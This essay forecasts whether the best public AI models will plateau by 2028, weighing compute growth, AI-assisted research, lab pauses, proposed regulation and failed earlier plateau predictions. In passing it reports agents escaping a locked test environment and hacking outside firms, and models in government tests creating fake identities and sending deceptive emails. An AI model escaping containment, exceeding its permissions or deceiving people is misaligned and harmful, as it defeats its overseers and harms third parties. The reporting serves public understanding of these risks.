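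So far the leading developers have been able to buy more computing power. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. *AI in 2030* put the largest training runs at about 2.5% of installed capacity. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and capacity 2.6-fold, that share would reach about 14% by May 2028. The world would have enough chips for such a run, but one developer would have to assemble and pay for them.

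### How long a trend lasts

Alexander's essay also includes an argument for people who distrust all such modelling. He agrees that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, but says this need not happen when someone starts looking for it. Forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to level off, but it continued. He also cites a failed S-curve forecast for AI.

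When a trend's causes are unknown, he recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, so the trend is seven years old and should run for about another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

That figure follows from treating the present as a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend is t years old and will last T years in all, t/T is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The trend breaks within the next s years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + s). The chance of this is

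P(break within s years) = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this gives 2/9, or 22%. For eighteen months it gives 1.5/8.5, or about 18%.

But a break would meet the test proposed earlier only if it came almost at the start of the eighteen months. At the pace since GPT-5, the index record rises by five points in about three months. The table gives the chance of a break in each period under different assumptions.

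| Assumption about the trend | Break within 18 months | Break within 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Began in 2019 | 18% | 3% |
| Began in 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 14% | 3% |
| Began with reasoning models in 2024 | 43% | 11% |
| Began in 2019, mean remaining life of seven years | 32% | 7% |

The choice of starting date matters most. Someone who treats the fast progress since 2024 as a separate trend should expect it to be more fragile, but if it ended, progress might return to the older, slower trend.

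The last row is included because Alexander states his rule both as an average and as a median. In the formula above, the median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite because a few trends would last extremely long. For the mean to be seven years within the same family of distributions (Pareto), the chance of survival, t/(t + s), has to be squared. The argument is consistent with either version.

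Treating the present as a random moment is also a problem, because people tend to ask whether a trend is ending when they have seen some reason to think so, such as rising costs. Alexander accepts that a good model of the causes is better than Lindy's law, and he asks those who predict a stop for a model that accounts for data-centre growth and better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues have such a model, but it predicts slower growth, mostly after 2028.

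Finally, a break in the trend can be a speed-up rather than a plateau, as was the one Epoch found in 2024. The latest record also points to faster progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted.

### AI that helps to build AI

If AI systems do part of the research, methods could keep improving even as new ideas get harder for people to find. The most detailed evidence that this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

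The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The 1.4 figure is arguably more relevant to a forecast about the best public model from any developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

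In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true if research is getting harder and AI help is making up the difference. Progress would then look steady but would slow without that help.

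Models can already run simple experiments by themselves. Benaich describes autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code, runs five-minute experiments overnight and keeps the changes that help. Nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous improvement, however, and Benaich still wants to see agents learn which experiments are worth running. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, reports that his group found limits in the creativity and judgement of agents doing open-ended research. But Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation found in one model is evidence only about that model at that date, though they concede that models could stop overcoming such limitations.

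Handing more work to AI does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. Benaich cites an Anthropic index in which Claude led 26% of measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's figures, said that companies had expected software output to increase enormously once AI wrote nearly all the code, but that delivery had sped up only moderately. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

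Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest kind of loop, each improvement leads to another that is r times as large. The loop sustains itself at r = 1, and when r is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − r) times the original one. Naam's estimate would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add 11% to 25% to the progress from other sources.

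Naam argues against a runaway explosion but still expects very rapid progress. His argument implies that AI help could not make up for a large shortfall in compute. He wrote in September, before METR's assessment, and argued partly from the lack of any signs of runaway acceleration. METR's figure for Anthropic counts against that part of his case, but the figure of 1.4 for all developers is only weak evidence against it.

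Others who replied concede part of his case. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, thought the essay rested on many assumptions and that AI would soon be strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), identifies a middle possibility, in which growth is faster than exponential but never runs away. Runaway growth would require the time for each cycle of self-improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero.

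A pause is less likely under any of these views, because even a weak loop adds to progress. How much less likely depends on compute, since AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas.

### What forecasters expect

METR's assessment has already changed one prominent forecast. In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project had barely changed its forecast dates (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

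The group took METR's figures to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. METR's report was the biggest influence on the new forecast, so the two should not count as separate evidence. However, one of the group's simpler methods extends the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and still reaches the superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, although in October its agents, working unaided, completed fewer than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

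None of these forecasts gives a probability of a plateau. Subtracting the 35–65% forecast from 100% doesn't give one either, because in most of the ways that forecast could fail, progress continues more slowly.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They themselves call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

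## The case that developers or governments will hold models back

The best public models could also stop improving if developers decline to sell stronger ones, or if governments delay releases or ban training runs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld models, and by the end of November the heads of both companies had called for limits on their own industry.

### The delays of 2026

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed in April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and the White House began preparing to vet such models.

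On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The public gets access after those partners, so customers could wait longer than 30 days, but the order doesn't specify how long that second stage lasts. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, and Trump had rejected an earlier draft that, The Next Web reports, proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release.

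On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for one to start.

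In August the White House showed companies its finished framework for vetting models, which it does not plan to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes its contents based on accounts from people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, and it limits use of a model by the developer's own staff during the review.

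OpenAI was meanwhile slowing down on its own. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had rated the already public GPT-5.6 Sol only "High". Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

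The next day, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused". He compared this to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though he noted that the laboratories had not formally agreed to do so.

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The next day six AI companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord did not commit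 the companies to slowing down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These delays did not produce a plateau. The index record rose 24 points between August 2025 and November 2026, a period that includes all of the delays, and Claude Fable 5.2 set its record within weeks of OpenAI shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. One developer's decision to hold a model back has little effect on how capable the best public models are if a rival is ready to release.

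### Waits, limits and a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a proposal for legislation on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of its five principles is a speed limit on AI that improves AI, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

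The 60 to 90 days apply to research inside the company, so the rule would not by itself stop a developer from selling the model on the first day. It would affect customers later by slowing work on the next model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

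On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grows. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

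Perplexity is e^L, where L is the pretraining loss from the Chinchilla formula. By that formula, a tenfold increase in compute would have cut Chinchilla's perplexity from about 7.0 to 6.4. Because perplexity depends on pretraining loss, a limit on it would mainly restrict pretraining. Developers could still improve their products in other ways, so the best public models could keep improving even if every laboratory had reached the limit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), arguing that the measure is easy to game and would lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning.

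The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It could produce a plateau, at least in the United States. But Casar says his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That Congress first meets in January 2027, and if the index record keeps rising at its recent pace, it will pass the plateau threshold of 179 about a month later.

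### How the delays compare with eighteen months

| Delay | What it holds up | Length | Share of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 3% |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use in its own AI research | 2 weeks per model | 3% |
| Government review | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | 5% |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 8% |
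| GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Release | At most 2 months | 11% |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use in AI research | 60–90 days per model | 11–16% |
| Rejected draft order | Release | 90 days | 16% |

To keep the record at or below 179 until May 2028, delays would have to total about fifteen months for every developer able to pass that score. Repeated short delays would not necessarily add up to that. If every model spends 90 days in review, customers get each one 90 days late, but after the first wait new models arrive as often as before. Delays that slow research can accumulate over several generations of models, but even the 126 days in Gould and Bostock's estimate are less than a quarter of the period.

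Longer delays have only been suggested. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions an AI Futures Project idea under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Amodei hopes for more time than his 60 to 90 days would give. His first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), says that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is about as long as the forecast pause, but he means that models would keep improving and reach those levels later. He wrote that "progress will still seem fast", and his second essay calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

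### Pausing release and pausing training

Customers would have no better model to buy during either a pause in release or a pause in training, but what happens after each is very different.

Suppose every developer stopped releasing models for eighteen months but kept developing them at the recent pace. Their internal models would gain about 29 index points. If METR's trend since 2023 continued, the first new release would have a time horizon about 18 times as long as that of the model it replaced. Customers would face several releases' worth of change at once, and an application builder might find that a feature it had spent a year on was now unnecessary.

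If developers stopped large training runs instead, they would have no hidden model to release. Researchers could still find better methods through small experiments and use them all at once when training resumed. annawang calls this build-up an algorithmic overhang. At the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, the better methods would have the same effect as twelve times the compute. By Whitfill and colleagues' relationship between compute and horizon, that would make the horizon about three times as long. Chips bought during the pause would add to the jump. The jump would come later than if developers released a hidden model, because a new training run takes months.

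A gap between internal and public models already exists. In August, OpenAI was studying a model that might be rated "Critical", while its customers had one rated "High". Outsiders can't measure this gap reliably because they learn about an internal model only when its developer chooses to describe it.

Holding back a release also does little to prevent accidents inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, before any customer had access to the model. This helps explain why Amodei's waiting period covers internal use and why OpenAI paused training. The government's scheme, only a few months older, was built around release. If developers take that reasoning seriously, future slowdowns will more often leave them with no stronger model in reserve.

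### Safety and self-interest

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and its progress could outpace developers' ability to understand and control it. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable but no worse behaved agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks extra time would be useful now because researchers can study today's models for deception and cheating. A slowdown would have made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

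Altman and Brockman's argument applies even if models don't misbehave. They write that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Others see a commercial motive. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Siegler lists similar suspicions: the laboratories may want to shut out competitors, hide a shortage of computing power, or cut spending before going public. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that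 would protect it from competition.

Some evidence supports this. Officials discussed the August framework with only a handful of companies, and smaller laboratories told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Investors may not object much when a developer slows down. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait.

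But commercial motives can't explain the incidents themselves, and some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the tests don't show how often this would happen in normal use. OpenAI also reports that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which it seems unlikely to accept just for appearances.

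A developer's motive for pausing affects when it would resume, but neither saving money nor concern about safety gives it a particular reason to wait eighteen months. A developer that is saving money will probably resume when a rival starts taking its customers. One worried about safety should resume when its safeguards are ready. Preparing them took OpenAI two weeks in one case, but the time is unpredictable in others.

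Some critics think the proposed delays are far too short for the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If governments adopted that view, the pause could last much longer than the forecast expects.

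### Competition from open-weight models

Developers might all prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each gains by continuing while the others pause. Open-weight models make this problem harder, because once someone has published a model's parameters, nobody can withdraw every copy.

The August framework appears to leave these models out. TechCentral.ie suggests the likely reason is competition with China, whose companies make many of the best ones. Nolan describes releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier.

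The further behind these competitors are, the longer a pause by closed developers could hold down the public record. The record has been rising by about 1.6 points a month. If the best open-weight models were six months behind and improved at that pace, they would match the paused leaders after six months and pass the 179 threshold after nine, around August 2027. They would stay below it for the full eighteen months only if they started more than fifteen months behind.

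This assumes that open-weight developers can keep up the same pace without anyone to follow, which is doubtful. Some developers train on the outputs of stronger models, a practice called distillation, and Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (Willison, 2026). If the strongest models were not released, competitors would have less to copy, and overtaking the leaders would be harder than catching up with them. A release pause could therefore slow open-weight developers too, though a longer pause would also give them more customers and more money for their own research.

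Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown could last long enough, because he thinks many years are needed and the American lead is far shorter. He wants international talks during a pause. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

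## What happened to earlier predictions of a plateau

At least once a year since 2023, someone has announced that foundation models had stalled or were about to. Enough time has passed to check most of these predictions. They tended to follow real disappointments. The first standstill lasted almost as long as the pause some investors now expect.

### From GPT-4 to o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. For most of the eighteen months in between, the best public models hardly improved at METR's tasks. On the Time Horizon 1.1 set, METR puts the time horizon of the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of the November 2023 version at 3.6. In spring 2024, Claude 3 Opus reached about four minutes and GPT-4 Turbo about three. GPT-4o reached six minutes in May, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 in June, and o1-preview 19.

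These readings are rough. The interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and on METR's original tasks the November 2023 version did noticeably better than the first, at 8.5 minutes against 5.4. But on both sets of tasks, the record first doubled in June 2024, fifteen months after GPT-4. The test proposed earlier allows at most one doubling in eighteen months. A plateau forecast made in March 2023 would have held for fifteen months but failed by the end of the eighteen, when the horizon was more than five times GPT-4's.

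The standstill is more striking because most of these horizons fall in the range where Fithian estimates that even a small gain in ability should lengthen the horizon a lot.

This was a plateau in the best public models, but not in the other three senses of the word. It is weak evidence about the returns to pretraining, because nobody tried a run much larger than GPT-4's in those months. The tests were far from saturated, since a model with a horizon of a few minutes fails most of METR's tasks. Users still had reason to want better models, because GPT-4's horizon at an 80% success rate was 37 seconds.

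Developers meanwhile made the same level of ability much cheaper and easier to use. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024. It described GPT-4o as twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. The context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, rose from about 8,000 tokens in the standard GPT-4, too few for a forty-page contract, to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo. Smaller models improved too. The horizon of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was nearly three times that of Claude 3 Opus, the company's largest.

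An application builder could have gained a good deal from those months even though the frontier was nearly still.

### The reports of November 2024

Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collected reports from three news organisations, all published in one week of November 2024, that larger training runs were disappointing AI companies. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini fell short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to an "age of wonder and discovery".

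The newsletter's author had suspected diminishing returns since December 2023, when Google's own benchmarks showed Gemini Ultra only slightly ahead of GPT-4. He now expected developers to keep being disappointed as they scaled up models of the same design.

The reports seem to have been right about Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and withdrew from its developer service less than five months later, on 14 July. But they were badly wrong as a sign that progress in general was about to stop. The best horizon was about 20 minutes in November 2024. Eighteen months later, in May 2026, the best public model that METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon had grown by a factor of 36, while even the trend since 2023 would have given a factor of 18.

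The explanation, reasoning models, was already available when the reports appeared, since o1-preview had been released two months earlier. In his 2023 piece the author had guessed that further progress might require changes that let models handle long, complex inputs and reason better about abstract concepts. Reasoning models went on to do largely that. Anyone who read the reports as announcing a plateau mistook trouble with pretraining for trouble with every method.

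### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. Two weeks later, in the blog post *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether current AI was about as good as it would get for a while. The post accompanied a longer article for The New Yorker. Newport pointed to lukewarm reviews of GPT-5 and to a petition in which more than 4,000 users asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. The AI commentator Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

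Newport also argued that pretraining had produced the broad leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that once it yielded less, companies turned to post-training, which brought narrower gains. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On this view, benchmark scores would keep rising, but the large practical leaps were over.

METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon does look modest, at about 2 hours 17 minutes against 1 hour 49 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, which was a month older. That is a gain of about a quarter, hardly more than the 10% or 20% leads that METR (2026) advises readers not to care about. But GPT-5's horizon was about 25 times as long as GPT-4's on the same tasks. Customers had already received most of that gain through o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Grok 4. When developers release models every few months, each is likely to look disappointing beside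 the last.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was also disappointed that month but drew a different conclusion. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then, and he saw no very large jumps in 2025 despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. But he calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up somewhat.

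Later models support his view. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon to be at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

Those 16 hours are not comparable with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. On the newer set GPT-5 scores 3 hours 34 minutes, so the growth by March was at least 4.5-fold rather than sevenfold. Mythos Preview was also not open to the public. The best public model at that point, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 12 hours, which is still more than three times GPT-5's after only six months.

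One measure did stay flat in autumn 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the length of task the model can complete with 80% reliability at 27 minutes, the same as GPT-5's on the original tasks. A customer who needed dependable results could reasonably have thought that models weren't improving. The flat period was short. On the newer tasks, the 80% horizon rose from 32 minutes for GPT-5 to 42 for Opus 4.5, 70 for Opus 4.6 and just over three hours for Mythos Preview.

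Newport's post will be eighteen months old in February 2027. Most of that time has passed, and the Epoch Capabilities Index record has already risen by nearly five times what the proposed test allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic to October 2025, only two months after the post.

His narrower claim, that post-training improves some abilities much more than others, has held up better. In METR's November 2026 update, models continued to improve exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the result, but lagged on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

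### The S-curve of February 2026

A team at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, made the most mathematical of these predictions. It argued that METR's own data showed progress already slowing. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The title makes a stronger claim than the abstract, where the team says its goal is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

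The paper first fits the time horizon with a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, which can be written as

h(d) = L / (1 + e^(−k(d − d₀)))

Here h is the horizon at date d, L is the ceiling, and k sets how fast the curve rises. The curve is steepest at the inflection date, d₀, which the team's fit put at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point. The best models then had horizons of about an hour and a half, so if the curve passed close to them, the ceiling was only about three hours.

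The data gave some reason to suspect a slowdown. The last model in the team's data was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, whose time horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes. GPT-5, released 104 days earlier, had reached 2 hours 17 minutes. If the record had kept doubling every 165 days, the pace METR then measured, it would have reached about three and a half hours. But METR called the result on-trend, and its interval of 75 to 350 minutes was consistent with both the trend and a slowdown.

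The fitting method also matters. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for old and new models. The Wharton team minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so an error of half an hour counts heavily, while GPT-3's nine-second horizon could be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting the fit. As a result, a handful of models from 2025 determined where the curve bent.

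### Why early data do not fix a ceiling

Suppose all the data come from well before the inflection. The exponential term in the denominator is then much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to

h(d) ≈ L e^(−kd₀) × e^(kd)

Well before its inflection, a logistic curve is nearly exponential. Data from that period can determine the growth rate k and the product L e^(−kd₀), but not the ceiling L and the inflection date d₀ separately. If the ceiling is ten times higher and the inflection comes ln(10)/k later, the early part of the curve looks the same. With a doubling time of 165 days, that delay is 548 days, or eighteen months.

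Logistic curves with different ceilings separate slowly, even as they approach the bend. Suppose one curve has a ceiling of 10 hours and another has a ceiling of 100, and both start on the same exponential path. When that path reaches one hour, the curves are at 55 and 59 minutes. When it reaches three hours, they are at 138 and 175 minutes. Both of these values are well inside METR's interval for GPT-5 on its original tasks, which ran from 68 to 281 minutes. METR doesn't fit logistic curves for a similar reason, because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

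The Wharton team could answer that its data extended past the bend, where a ceiling does become visible, but the only evidence for the bend was a few months of measurements with very wide uncertainty intervals.

The next models soon showed that the forecast was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, above a three-hour ceiling, though the interval extended down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound was well above the curve. Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper that predicted the plateau first in a "Hall of Fame" of mistaken forecasts that a trend was about to flatten.

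### Base and reasoning components

The paper's second model is harder to dismiss than the first. It treats capability as the product of a base component and a reasoning component, each following its own S-curve. The reasoning component begins with o1-preview in September 2024.

While both components are far below their ceilings, each grows exponentially, and their product looks like a single exponential whose growth rate is the sum of theirs, since e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t). When the base component levels off, growth drops to the rate of reasoning alone. When reasoning also levels off, progress stops unless a third component has appeared. The paper proves a general version for any number of components. Progress can therefore stall soon after a long exponential run if new components stop appearing.

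This is close to Alexander's comparison with the airspeed record, except that the Wharton team assumes no new breakthrough comparable to another engine, and acknowledges that progress in its model plateaus unless there is one on the scale of reasoning. The team also concedes that it tested its curves only on the data used to fit them, and that its models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, which makes a good fit easier.

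The second model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so Opus 4.6 did not refute it. Only models released since July can test it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, frontier models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of flattening. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers found a third component or reasoning had a higher ceiling than the team estimated.

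### Other forecasts that have come due

People who expected fast progress also have a mixed record. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, scored predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. The review judged that Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 had failed. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best model got about 37%. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of ten hard tasks by then. The review warns that most people who make bold short-term predictions expect a lot from AI.

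The same review collected forecasts made in 2025 about later years. The table scores some of them as of early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast made in 2025 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Julian Schrittwieser | Models work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | Right on METR's tasks at 50% success, wrong at 80% |
| Eric Schmidt | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | Right by autumn 2026 |
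| OpenAI | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | Too cautious |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Horizon doubles about every 170 days and reaches two weeks around the start of 2028 | Too cautious so far |
| Bindu Reddy | AGI that automates work is at least 18 months away | Right so far |
| David Patterson | AI capable of all jobs by the end of 2026, with "zero chance" of missing | Wrong, barring a surprise this month |
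| François Chollet | The AI bubble bursts in 2026 | Has not happened |

The forecasts that overestimated progress were about whole jobs, while those that underestimated it were about tasks with checkable answers, most clearly mathematics.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%, and puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. One of the failed predictions in the LessWrong review had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, but it was proved with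 another company's models, about eleven months after the prediction's deadline.

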